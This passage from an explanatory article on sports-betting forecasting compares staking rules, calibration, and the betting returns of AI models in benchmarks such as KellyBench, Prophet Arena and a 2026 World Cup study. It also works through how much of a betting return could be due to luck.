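| Double Kelly (16.7%) | 0.00% | −1.66% |

Betting half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the full stake's growth if the forecaster is right and a quarter of its loss if the forecaster is wrong. Betting double the Kelly stake produces no growth even if the forecaster is right. Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, tested staking rules on horse racing, basketball and football and concluded that precautions such as betting less than the full Kelly stake are necessary in practice. Fractional Kelly with an adaptive fraction did well in most of their settings.

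The logarithm of bankroll growth, which KellyBench uses as its season score, is this same growth added up over all bets.

### Stakes that match the Brier score

The Brier score is also linked to profit, but through a different staking rule. For every strictly proper score, Gu and colleagues found stakes that make an expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market on that score, as long as trading costs are small. For the Brier score, the bettor holds 2 × (p − q) prediction-market contracts on each result, where p is the forecaster's probability and q is the price of a contract. A negative number means selling contracts, which is a bet against the result.

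In the example match the bettor buys 0.076 contracts on the away team and sells 0.070 on the home team and 0.006 on the draw. The profit in each case is the forecaster's lead on the Brier score plus the squared distance between the forecast and the market:

| Actual result | Lead on the Brier score | Squared distance | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | −0.0461 | 0.0027 | −0.0434 |
| Draw | +0.0179 | 0.0027 | +0.0206 |
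| Away win | +0.0999 | 0.0027 | +0.1026 |

The squared distance is never negative, so a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market over a season makes money with these stakes at fair prices. A forecaster with a slightly worse score than the market can also make money.

Kelly stakes don't have this guarantee, as an example from Gu and colleagues shows. A forecaster gives three results probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, the market's probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market, 1.26 against 1.32, but loses 28% on average by spreading money across the results in proportion to the forecast.

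Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is correct. The log score also explains the loss. The forecaster gave a probability of 4% to the result that happens 80% of the time, while the market gave it 10%. The forecaster's expected log score is therefore much worse than the market's, at 2.73 against 2.09. Kelly growth depends on the log score, so the money was bound to shrink.

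Gu and colleagues also compared the staking rules on 94,453 forecasts by AI models for events on prediction markets, ignoring the bets' effect on prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probabilities were better than the market's, and it returned 38.9% with Brier stakes but lost everything with Kelly stakes. The Kelly stake approaches the whole bankroll as the forecast probability approaches 100%, so a few overconfident forecasts can ruin a forecaster who is better than the market on average.

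### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if the results they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. This matters for betting because the Kelly formula sets the stake as if the stated probability were correct. Someone who gives every match the league's average chances of a home win, draw and away win is well calibrated, but their forecasts give no useful information about any particular match. A good forecaster is also sharp, giving high probabilities to results that happen and low ones to results that don't.

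Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, splits the average scores of football forecasts into parts for reliability and discrimination. Foulley tested the method on Champions League forecasts from statistical models, which had reasonably good reliability compared with the bookmakers' odds.

Pitcan found that the Serie A model was better calibrated than the market on home wins but less sharp. The calibration test fits a line between the stated chance of a home win and how often the home team won, both expressed as log-odds. A slope of 1 means the probabilities are spread out by the right amount. The model's slope was 0.995 and the market's was 1.103. According to the fitted lines, the home team won about 26% of the time when the market gave it a 30% chance, and about 29% of the time when the model did.

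The model was better calibrated than the market only for home wins. The calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies within groups of similar forecasts. For home wins it was 2.1 percentage points for the model and 2.9 for the market. The market had the smaller error for draws (1.0 against 1.5) and away wins (2.5 against 2.7). The forecaster that gave league averages for every match had the smallest error for home and away wins, although its accuracy was only 40.6%.

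The market's probabilities score better than the goals model's because they are sharper. Pitcan mixed the two sets of probabilities in different proportions, and the mix with the best log score gave the model no weight. Adding a second model, based on shots on target, improved the goals model but not the market. Well-calibrated probabilities can still be useful for other purposes, such as simulating a club's chance of relegation, but a bettor needs information that the price doesn't already contain.

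### Choosing a model by calibration or by accuracy

Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*, tested whether bettors should choose a model for its calibration or its accuracy. They trained models on several seasons of NBA basketball and simulated bets on one season at published odds.

| Models chosen by | Average return | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | +34.69% | +36.93% |
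| Accuracy | −35.17% | +5.56% |

Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting*, describe the difference between returns of +34.69% and −35.17% as "69.86% higher average returns". The difference is 69.86 percentage points. A percentage increase makes no sense here because the starting figure is a loss.

The direction of Walsh and Joshi's result is plausible, since a bettor who compares probabilities with odds needs the probabilities to be right, but its size is much less convincing. A return of 35% is extraordinary for a market as closely watched as the NBA, where none of Zimmermann's models made a profit over a whole season, and the result comes from one season of bets.

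In *Accuracy Without Profit*, Shams (2025) ran a similar test on football, using three common types of machine-learning model to forecast the Premier League from 2006 to 2021. The models were trained only on earlier seasons, and their inputs included the bookmakers' odds and each team's recent form.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 51.07% | 0.638 | +0.29% |
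| LightGBM | 51.79% | 0.609 | −1.10% |
| Random forest | 52.83% | 0.586 | −2.01% |

The order of the models by return is the reverse of their order by both accuracy and Brier score, a proper score that penalises poor calibration. Shams presents the reversal for accuracy as evidence that accuracy misleads bettors, but the table can't show that choosing models by their probabilities would have worked better. The returns differ by only 2.3 points over several thousand bets, so luck may have produced the order. In any case, a bettor needs to know how each model compares with the odds, because a model can beat the other two and still be worse than the odds.

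In Shams's comparison of stakes, $10,000 grew to $11,611 with flat bets of $100 and fell to $9,206 with Kelly stakes. The model's calibration error was 11 percentage points, and teams it gave a 60% chance won about 49% of the time. Overconfidence of that size makes Kelly stakes far too large.

### Calibrated overall, overconfident on the bets

A forecaster can be calibrated over all matches and still overconfident on the ones they bet on. Suppose a team's true chance of winning is always 45.5% and the odds are always 2.20. A forecaster gives the team a 50% chance in half the matches and 41% in the other half, so the average forecast is right. They bet only on the 50% forecasts. They expect to earn 10% on each bet but break even on average, because they bet only when their forecast is too high.

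*JockeyBench* (2026), a test of AI models on horse racing, found this pattern on a large scale. The models gave probabilities and then placed only value bets. Seven of the nine models underestimated how often their top picks won, but all nine overestimated how often the horses they bet on won. GLM-5.3-Flash gave the horses it bet on an average chance of 16.8%, and 5.2% of them won.

That model lost 56% of the money staked with Kelly stakes and 55% when every bet was the same size, so Kelly staking did not cause its losses.

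## What happened when AI models were scored on returns as well as accuracy?

Ding and colleagues had four AI models forecast and bet on the 2026 World Cup, and KellyBench had five do the same through a Premier League season. Prophet Arena, which covers events of all kinds, calculates what betting on a model's probabilities would have earned. In the World Cup study and Prophet Arena, ranking the models by returns gave a very different order from ranking them by forecast scores, but in KellyBench the two rankings agreed.

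### Four models at the World Cup

Ding and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode. About 24 hours before each of the 104 matches, every model searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. After the match, it received the final score and wrote a review of its forecast. The matches took place after the models' training, so no model could have memorised the results.

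| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.471 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.473 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.483 | 0.821 | +3.7% |
| Claude | 66.3% | 0.470 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
| Market | 68.3% | 0.469 | 0.807 | +10.0% |

The Brier and log scores in the table are averages over the whole tournament, calculated from Ding and colleagues' separate figures for the group stage and the knockout rounds. The market's return comes from betting $100 on every favourite.

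The four models were about equally accurate, with the best making 71 correct picks and the worst 68. All four, and the market, got 23 of the 32 knockout matches right, so the difference in the models' totals came entirely from the group stage. Claude and Grok had nearly the same Brier score, but their returns were 28 percentage points apart. Gemini made a profit despite ranking last of the four on accuracy and on both probability scores.

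The market's lead was also small. It had the best Brier score over all 104 matches by only 0.001, and Grok had a slightly better log score. Gemini was ahead of the market on Brier score in the group stage, by 0.485 to 0.486, and the other three models were ahead of it in the knockout rounds, where Grok scored 0.425 and the market 0.431. These figures, from Ding and colleagues' own paper, are inconsistent with its statement that the market had the best Brier score in both phases of the tournament.

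It is also unclear how good the market's forecasts were at this World Cup. Schröder and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.498 for bookmakers on the same 104 matches, compared with 0.469 in Ding and colleagues' study. Schröder and colleagues used closing odds, which normally forecast better than the opening odds Ding and colleagues used, so their score should have been the lower (better) one. The two groups may have recorded some odds or results differently. The gap of 0.029 is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models, so Brier scores from the two studies can't be compared with each other.

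All four models made the same pick in 96 matches and disagreed in only eight. ChatGPT and Grok each got 33 matches wrong, so all four models must have been wrong together in at least 25. Ding and colleagues show only eight matches that all four missed, so these appear to be a selection. In four of those eight, the favourite drew after 90 minutes and then lost on penalties.

Other models also make forecasts this similar to one another. The six tested in WorldCup Arena (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) followed the favourites closely. Schröder and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.943 between the probabilities of any two of their seven models under identical conditions. The forecasts are probably similar partly because the models read the same pages. With web search, the share of the models' written justifications that mentioned odds or betting markets was 60 percentage points higher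 than without it.

### How the same picks produced different returns

Two bettors who back the same teams can get very different returns because larger stakes count for more. Suppose both back a favourite at odds of 1.40, which wins, and another at 2.10, which loses. Both are 50% accurate, but the one who staked $80 on the first and $20 on the second makes $12, while the one who staked $20 on the first and $80 on the second loses $72.

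The models at the World Cup used very different stakes, averaging $84 per bet for Gemini and $27 for ChatGPT.

A model could also bet against the market's favourite, as Claude did in its losing bet on Panama at odds of 3.20. Such bets did badly at this World Cup because favourites won more often than their odds implied. With a 5% margin, favourites priced near 48% and 62%, the two groups described earlier, would have had odds of about 1.98 and 1.54, and backing them would have returned a profit of roughly 23% and 20%. Spreading the money over the other two results, in proportion to their prices, would have lost about 30% in the first group and 45% in the second.

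Cautious forecasts lead a bettor towards these losing bets. Ding and colleagues found that the top picks of all four models, and of the market, won more often than their stated probabilities implied. When a model gives the favourite an even lower chance than the market does, the draw or the outsider looks like a value bet. Claude did this with Türkiye and Spain in the matches discussed earlier. A small error in the probabilities barely affects the Brier score, but it can move the whole stake to a different result.

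If Claude's money on favourites earned the same 10% as a flat stake, at least a quarter of its total stakes must have gone on other results to produce its loss. That minimum assumes every one of those other bets lost, so the share was larger if some won. Claude may also have put its largest stakes on favourites that lost, which would produce the same loss with fewer bets against the market.

Grok is at the other extreme. It bet on all 104 matches and went against the favourite in only about five. Its bets were nearly the same as a flat stake on every favourite, so its 10.3% return is close to the 10.0% from that strategy.

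Ding and colleagues say in their abstract, and repeat in a figure, that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models. But their table shows that Grok gained 33% on its five or so bets of this kind, so the claim holds for only three of the models. Grok's gain is weak evidence of good judgement, since one winner at long odds can make five bets profitable overall, but the abstract should not have included Grok in the claim.

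A flat stake on every favourite made a profit of $1,041, more than any of the four models, though Grok earned slightly more per dollar staked. The winning favourites paid 1.61 on average, so the flat stake would have lost money if seven fewer of them had won. How much of any such return is due to chance needs to be assessed separately.

When the models' reviews after each match named something they had given too much weight, it was most often the quality of the favourite's squad (40%) or its attack (38%). Ding and colleagues suggest that future systems should discount a favourite's talent on paper when it faces a disciplined defence. That may be right for particular matches, but as a general habit it would have lost money at this World Cup, where the odds already underrated the favourites.

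The models also differed in how often their reviews of wrong picks called the forecast incorrect, from 36% for one model to 86% for another. A low share is not necessarily a sign of evasion, because a 60% forecast may have been good even if the pick was wrong.

### A Premier League season in KellyBench

Grady and colleagues gave their models a harder task than placing one bet per match. Each model started the 2023–24 season with £220 (scaled to £100,000 in the published results) and worked through 120 matchdays in order. It had match records since 1993, player statistics since 2008 and the closing odds for the day's matches. It could bet on the match result or on whether the match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The models had to write their own forecasting programs, choose their bets and update their methods as new results came in.

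Five models played the season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Average number of bets | Log score behind the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | 0.068 |
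| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | 0.080 |

"Return" here means the change in the bankroll over the season, whereas the World Cup figures divide the profit by the money staked. A bettor who stakes the same bankroll many times over can lose 50% of it while losing only 5% of the money staked, so GPT-5.4's −7.9% can't be compared with Claude's −18.1% at the World Cup.

Every model lost money on average, and three of the 25 runs ended with a profit. Six runs ended with nothing. KellyBench scores models by the logarithm of bankroll growth, so one such run makes a model's average score minus infinity. GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi would tie for last on that score, which may be why the results table uses the average bankroll instead.

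The last column measures forecasting separately from staking by comparing each model's log score with the market's on the bets the model placed. Every model scored worse than the market. Models with a larger gap lost more, except that the first two had the same gap. Five models is a small sample, but this pattern supports the view of Grady and colleagues that poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses and bad staking added to them.

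The gap covers only the bets placed. As with the horse-racing forecasts in the previous section, the forecasts behind those bets are the ones most likely to be too high, so the gap over all matches was probably smaller.

### Failures of forecasting

In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling teams newly promoted from the division below. Three clubs were promoted that season, and one of them, Luton, had no Premier League matches in the data. Programs trained on those records produced absurd forecasts.

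One Claude run shows what follows from such a forecast. On the opening day, Burnley, newly promoted, played Manchester City, the champions.

| Result | Odds | Claude's probability | Probability × odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.00 | 40.1% | 3.21 |
| Draw | 5.50 | 26.9% | 1.48 |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 33.0% | 0.44 |

Claude's program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, more than three times the chance implied by the odds. The Kelly formula gave a stake of 31.5% of the bankroll, or £69. The program bet a quarter of that, £17, along with £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. Manchester City won 3-0, and Claude lost all three bets, £28 of its £220. The staking rule worked correctly and limited the loss to an eighth of the bankroll, but the 40.1% estimate was wrong.

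Claude then rebuilt the program so that its probabilities stayed closer to the bookmaker's odds. This run fell to £135 and recovered to £219, almost exactly where it had started. Other runs recognised the problem but didn't fix it. One GLM-5 run noticed that Luton had no record and refused to bet on its matches, but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted clubs. A Kimi run calculated a supposed edge of 233% on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league, because its program used the club's win rate over three decades.

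Draws and outsiders caused trouble in 22 runs, as many as promoted clubs did. GLM-5 built a fixed 25% chance of a draw into one program. That is close to the historical average, but the season had unusually many goals and only 82 draws in 380 matches (21.6%). A forecaster who always assumes 25% will keep mistaking correctly priced draws for good bets.

Many programs looked profitable before the season started. In seven runs, information about the results leaked into the model's test data, and the most extreme test showed a return of 9,858%. Claude used that program unchanged all season and made 21.5%, the best of its five runs. Grady and colleagues attribute this return to the program's small stakes, which were a quarter of the Kelly stake, capped at 8% of the bankroll.

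Retraining was associated with better results. Runs that kept retraining their programs lost 11.1% on average, runs that did so partly lost 49.6%, and runs that never did lost 70.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude did much of the retraining and were the best models anyway, so this comparison exaggerates the effect. Comparing Gemini's runs with each other is fairer. The only one that retrained made 33.7%, and the other four lost 91% on average, though one run is little to go on. The number of runs that never retrained is also unclear, because the paper gives 7 of 25 in a table and "the majority" in its text.

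### Failures of staking

In nine runs the model had no principled way of setting stakes, and in seven it wrote correct code for the Kelly formula but never used it. In one run, Gemini staked 38% of its bankroll on 13 bets on a single matchday, and it went bankrupt. Another Gemini run also went bankrupt after lowering its threshold until it accepted bets with an expected loss of 10% by its own forecasts, so forecast errors don't explain the decision to place those bets.

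Kimi made the largest single mistake when it sent a garbled command and staked 98% of its bankroll on Burnley against Luton. Kimi also had the run with the highest share of winning bets in the benchmark, 62.3%. Its bankroll rose 70% before Kimi abandoned the program that had chosen the bets. Errors in its commands and the compulsory bets on each matchday then reduced the bankroll to £25, a loss of 89%.

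GPT-5.4 avoided ruin with simple staking rules, usually betting a fixed 4% to 8% of its bankroll. In its best run, it lost ten bets in a row in the spring, then made a profit of £77.76 from an £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa at odds of 10. That was slightly more than the run's profit for the whole season.

Small stakes can't make a poor forecast profitable, but they limit the loss. Claude mostly staked its minimum of £2 to £5. A bettor with no advantage over the market who placed 202 such bets at a 5.3% margin would expect to lose between 9% and 23% of a £220 bankroll. The margin alone could therefore account for Claude's 11.2% loss, but not for Gemini's and Kimi's losses.

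In one run, GPT-5.4 spent about 160 steps building a forecasting program, found that its log score was slightly worse than the market's (0.974 against 0.971), and bet one penny at a time on 60% of the matchdays. This was good judgement, but it also shows a weakness in scoring models by return. A model that bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays could lose at most £1.20, or 0.5%, and would beat the average return of all five models without forecasting anything.

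Some errors lowered the return for reasons unrelated to forecasting or staking. In 13 runs the model didn't use the betting tools correctly, and in eight it declared the season over while matches remained. One Kimi run did so 39 times. Similarly, in the tournament test by Shianifar and Faiud, two assistants lost all their knockout points because of a missing or unreadable answer.

### Could anyone have made money that season?

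Grady and colleagues also gave two people a week each to attempt the task. One had two years of experience building football models, and the other was an AI researcher new to betting. As a further comparison, they used the Dixon–Coles model, a standard statistical method from 1997 that estimates teams' attacking and defensive strength.

| Bettor | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced football modeller | +5.1% | 39 |
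| AI researcher | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 (average of five runs) | −7.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (average of five runs) | −11.2% | 202 |
| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |

The paper says at one point that the Dixon–Coles model outperformed all the AI models, but Dixon–Coles lost more than GPT-5.4 and Claude did and beat only the other three.

With few exceptions, forecasters that placed fewer bets had better returns. A bet loses about 5% of the stake on average unless the forecast is better than the odds, so a bettor who seldom finds favourable odds does better by betting rarely. The experienced modeller tried about 260 measures of team strength and kept fewer than ten. By the modeller's own probabilities, the 39 bets still had a 38% chance of losing money overall.

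The five AI models may have used too little of what they had. Experts from betting funds helped write a 52-point checklist of good practice, covering matters such as promoted clubs and the size of stakes. Claude scored highest of the models, at 26.5%, while the experienced modeller scored 73.1%. When Claude was given the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. A collection of more than 30 research papers on forecasting and betting didn't help. Claude read the accompanying summary and skipped much of the rest.

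These models had probably seen the results of the 2023–24 season in training, which could only have made the task easier. Before the opening match, GPT-5.4 wrote that Burnley had lost it 3-0, but it still followed its forecasting program, as the instructions required. Grady and colleagues found no sign that models used such knowledge. It would be hard to detect a model that did so without mentioning it, but a season of losses does not suggest cheating.

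### Two rankings in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena scored 23 AI models, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. Yang and colleagues used the rule described earlier, which puts one dollar on each yes/no question, to turn each model's probabilities into bets and calculate its Average Return. In this table, always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and an Average Return of 1 means breaking even. The market is also ranked, which makes 24 places.

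| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Average Return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 20 | 0.805 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

The 23 models' rankings by accuracy and by return were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-4o, an older model in the bottom half by Brier score, had the second-best return. DeepSeek-R1 had a worse Brier score than always answering 50% would give, but a higher return than Grok 4.

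No model broke even. The market's own entry, which always matches the price, scored 0.899, so a bettor without an opinion loses roughly 10 cents per dollar under this rule. Nine of the 23 models did better, but the uncertainty ranges are wide, with Claude Opus 4.1's running from about 0.89 to 1.08.

The two scores disagree partly because they weight events differently. The Brier score gives each of the 1,367 events the same weight, while the Average Return, as Yang and colleagues define it, gives the same weight to each of the 72,136 questions within those events. An event with 50 possible answers therefore counts 50 times in the return and once in the Brier score. A football match has three questions, so it carries little weight in the return compared with a market on who will win a championship.

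Adjusting for risk changed the ranking again. By Sharpe ratio, OpenAI's o3 came first and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first to 14th, which suggests that much of Claude's return came from a few large wins.

Sport made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events, but these included much more than football, and the published returns cover all subjects together. The published results show the effect of sport only on Brier scores, which Yang and colleagues recalculated for five models on smaller sets of events with less sport. GPT-5's score improved from 0.179 to 0.146 when sport was half the events and to 0.128 when it was a quarter, and the market's improved from 0.188 to 0.149. Sports events seem to be harder to forecast than the rest, but the order of the five models stayed the same. It is not known whether their order by return would also stay the same, so the ranking by profit is weak evidence about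 which model would do best at betting on football.

### Newer models and league matches

The World Cup studies used newer model versions than KellyBench did, with GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6. A better result at the World Cup doesn't show that these versions would do better over a season, because the World Cup task was much simpler. The models had to name a result and a stake, but didn't have to build a forecasting program or protect a bankroll for nine months.

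LLM-SoccerArena could supply part of the missing evidence. Its published results cover only the World Cup, but Schröder and colleagues announced that it would continue with the 2026–27 seasons of La Liga, the Premier League and the Bundesliga, all starting in August 2026, and add new models as they appear. The models report probabilities without stakes, so the benchmark's scores don't directly measure betting returns. However, it stores every forecast with the time it was made, so anyone with the odds from that time could calculate returns by applying the same staking rule to every model. Wang and colleagues also designed WorldCupArena (July 2026) for reuse in leagues and cups.

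Grady and colleagues plan a live version of KellyBench too, once models start to do well on the past season. Using live matches would remove the doubt about what the models remember. One run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, so five runs each for a handful of models is already expensive.

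## How much of a betting return is luck?

Backing every favourite with the same stake at the 2026 World Cup returned 10.0%. How often a bettor with no advantage would do that well depends mainly on the odds and the number of bets.

### The spread of a single bet

A bet of 1 at fair odds o wins with probability 1/o and makes a profit of o − 1. Otherwise it loses 1. The average profit is zero, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is:

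variance = (1/o) × (o − 1)² + (1 − 1/o) × 1² = o − 1

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a result typically falls from the average. For a single bet it is √(o − 1).

| Fair odds | Chance of winning | Profit if the bet wins | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 71.4% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.00 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5.00 | 20.0% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
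| 10.00 | 10.0% | 9.00 | 3.00 |

For bets on different matches, the variances add up. The typical deviation of the total profit therefore grows with the square root of the number of bets, while the money staked grows with the number itself. Dividing one by the other gives the standard error of the return, which is how far the return of a whole series of bets typically strays from its long-run average:

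standard error of the return = √(average odds − 1) ÷ √(number of bets)

A few bets at long odds can cause most of this variation. Suppose a bettor places 90 bets at odds of 1.40 and 10 bets at odds of 10.00. The 90 bets have a combined variance of 36 and the 10 bets a combined variance of 90, so a tenth of the bets account for 71% of the variance. The standard error of the return is 11.2 percentage points, compared with 6.3 if all 100 bets had odds of 1.40.

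Unequal stakes also make the return noisier. If a bettor stakes $100 on one match and $10 on each of nine others at the same odds, the return varies as much as it would with 3.3 equal bets. This affects the AI models at the World Cup, which chose their own stakes. Claude placed 73 bets, many on draws and outsiders. If their average odds were 3.00, the standard error of its return would be 17 percentage points even with equal stakes, almost as large as its 18.1% loss.

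### The favourites' 10% return

At odds of 2.00, the return on 104 flat bets has a standard error of 9.8 percentage points. The favourites at the World Cup had shorter odds, averaging 1.61 for those that won, so the standard error for bets on them is roughly 8 points.

The 10% return is about 1.25 standard errors above zero. A range of two standard errors on either side, which covers the true value about 95% of the time, runs from −6% to +26%. A bettor who breaks even in the long run would get a return of 10% or more about one time in ten.

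Bookmakers' odds include a margin, so a bettor without an advantage should expect to lose about 5%. Such a bettor would make a return of 10% or more only about 3% of the time, which is some evidence that the odds underrated favourites at this tournament. But people would also have noticed if outsiders or draws had done unusually well, and the chance that at least one such pattern stands out at a World Cup is much higher than 3%.

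Accuracy over the same 104 matches has a smaller standard error than the return. At an accuracy of 65% it is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 104), or 4.7 percentage points. But a correct call also changes accuracy by less. One more correct call adds 1.0 point to accuracy and, at odds of 1.61, 1.5 points to the return. If every bet has the same odds, the return is accuracy multiplied by the odds, minus 1, so both scores separate skill from luck equally well. When the odds vary widely, luck affects the return more, because a few calls at long odds determine most of it.

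### How many bets a small advantage needs

Researchers usually treat a result as unlikely to be luck if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The number of bets at which a return r reaches that point is:

number of bets = 1.96² × (o − 1) ÷ r²

| Return | Bets needed at odds of 1.40 | At odds of 2.00 | At odds of 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,842 | 9,604 | 38,416 |
| 5% | 615 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
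| 10% | 154 | 384 | 1,537 |

A Premier League season has 380 matches, so someone who bets on every match at odds of 2.00 needs about 25 seasons to show that a 2% return is not luck. Halving the return quadruples the number of bets needed.

Even 9,604 bets may not be enough. A bettor whose true advantage is 2% will have a measured return above 2% only half the time, so there is a 50% chance that the result will still look like luck. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, the bettor needs about 19,600 bets, or 52 seasons. The advantage would probably not last that long, since bookmakers improve their odds and teams change.

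Kaunitz and colleagues simulated a betting strategy that returned 3.5% on 56,435 bets, one of the few samples large enough to make luck an implausible explanation. At the strategy's average odds of 2.30, the standard error of the return is about 0.5 percentage points, so the return is about seven standard errors above zero. A single tournament has too few matches to provide such evidence about any forecaster.

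### Comparing forecasters on the same matches

Comparing two forecasters on the same matches takes much less data than measuring each one separately, because they share most of the luck. For example, if a favourite concedes a last-minute goal, everyone who backed it loses.

Gemini's Brier score was 0.001 better than that of the closing odds. The odds' own score has a 95% interval from 0.424 to 0.584, so from the separate scores alone we could say almost nothing about which forecaster was ahead. Schröder and colleagues also calculated the difference match by match, and its interval runs only from −0.006 to 0.008. This interval is about a tenth as wide and shows that the two forecasts were nearly equally good.

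The same method works for returns. Suppose two forecasters bet 1 unit on each of the 104 matches and make the same pick in all but eight, where one backs the home team and the other the away team, both at fair odds of 2.60. The 96 shared bets cancel out, and the standard error of the gap between their returns is about 6 percentage points. Treating the two returns as independent would give about 11 points. Even with the smaller standard error, a lead of less than 12 points could easily be luck.

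When a benchmark has many questions or bets on each match, the calculation has to treat each match as a single unit. A 4-0 win settles the match result, the handicap and the number of goals together, so seven correct answers about it are not independent evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore resampled whole matches in their bootstrap, which gave a range of −49 to +94 for Claude's 22-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the match questions.

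Resampling matches captures only the luck in match results. A model can also make different choices each time it attempts the same task. GPT-5.4 did so in the KellyBench runs of Grady and colleagues, where its returns on the same season ranged from −32.9% to +34.1%. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

Publishing an interval with each return would reveal such problems. Ding and colleagues warn that the differences between their models have wide intervals, but their table of returns doesn't include intervals.

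### Trying many strategies

The 1.96 threshold is meant for testing a single strategy. A worthless strategy passes it in the profitable direction about 2.5% of the time, so someone who tries 30 independent worthless strategies has a 53% chance that at least one will pass. With a threshold of 3, that chance falls to 4%.

In *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022) argue for a threshold of 3 in betting research. They reviewed 628 tests of simple betting rules from 46 papers, mostly on American football and basketball. These rules include always backing the home team and backing a team that has just had a week off.

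The bets were on point spreads, the American name for handicaps, which give each side about a 50% chance. Because of the bookmaker's margin, a bettor usually has to win 52.4% of bets to break even. For each rule, the review calculated a z-statistic, the number of standard errors between the rule's win rate and a benchmark. The benchmark was 50% to test whether the rule differed from random betting and 52.4% to test whether it made a profit.

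| Result | Share of the 628 tests |
|---|---|
| Profitable in its own sample, betting either with or against the rule | over 50% |
| Different from random betting, usual threshold | 18% |
| Different from random betting, threshold of 3 | 3% |
| Profitable, usual threshold | 7% |
| Profitable, threshold of 3 | 0% |

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for many tests, divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 628 tests, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.95. That is too strict here because many of the tests are nearly identical. For example, one paper tested home underdogs with a head start of 8.5 points and again with 9 points in the same seasons. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore applied three corrections to 85 tests that overlapped less, and every corrected threshold was at least 3. Even if researchers had run only 20 tests, Bonferroni's threshold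 would be above 3.

Several well-known betting rules also failed when researchers tried them on new matches. Backing home teams in American football's playoffs looked very profitable, and home underdogs beat the spread over 70% of the time. A later study with a large sample of basketball games and newer American football games found no advantage. Across the review, the rules tested on the most games were unprofitable, and the profitable ones tended to come from small samples, as we would expect if the profits were due to luck.

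There are reasons not to read too much into the 0%. The review acknowledges that people who find a profitable rule may use it and keep it secret, but says it is unlikely that many such rules escaped so much research. A higher threshold also makes a small advantage easier to miss. At odds of 2.00, a 2% return needs 22,500 bets to reach three standard errors. The review is therefore strong evidence against simple rules that earn 10%, but much weaker evidence against rules that earn 1% or 2%.

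### Thirty strategies on 539 football matches

In *Evaluating profitability in sports betting using probabilistic models and betting strategies*, Pál and Bíró (2025) combined six ways of forecasting football matches with five ways of staking to make 30 strategies. The staking rules were flat stakes, flat stakes on value bets only, Kelly stakes, and two rules that raise the stake after each loss, one of which, Martingale, doubles it.

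A simulation drew 10,000 groups of 25 matches from 539 matches played from March to May 2025. Each betting strategy started every group with 10,000 units of money, and the flat stake was 1,000 units. The two strategies that raise stakes after losses often went bankrupt. The most accurate forecasting method, a version of the Elo ratings used in chess, was right 48.6% of the time but lost a little money with Kelly stakes.

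Only one strategy was consistently profitable, with an average return of 10.17%. It used Kelly stakes and a new forecasting method called the Veto model. The model multiplies a team's recent share of wins by the share of recent matches its opponent failed to win, and does the same for the opponent. It then estimates the chance of a draw from both teams' recent draws and scales the three numbers to add up to 100%.

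The 10,000 groups make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Each match appears in about 464 groups on average, so the simulation shows how results vary across reshufflings of the same 539 matches, not how the strategy would do on other matches. Pál and Bíró break down the strategy's bets by odds, and dividing the number of bets in each row of that breakdown by 464 gives roughly the number of different matches behind it.

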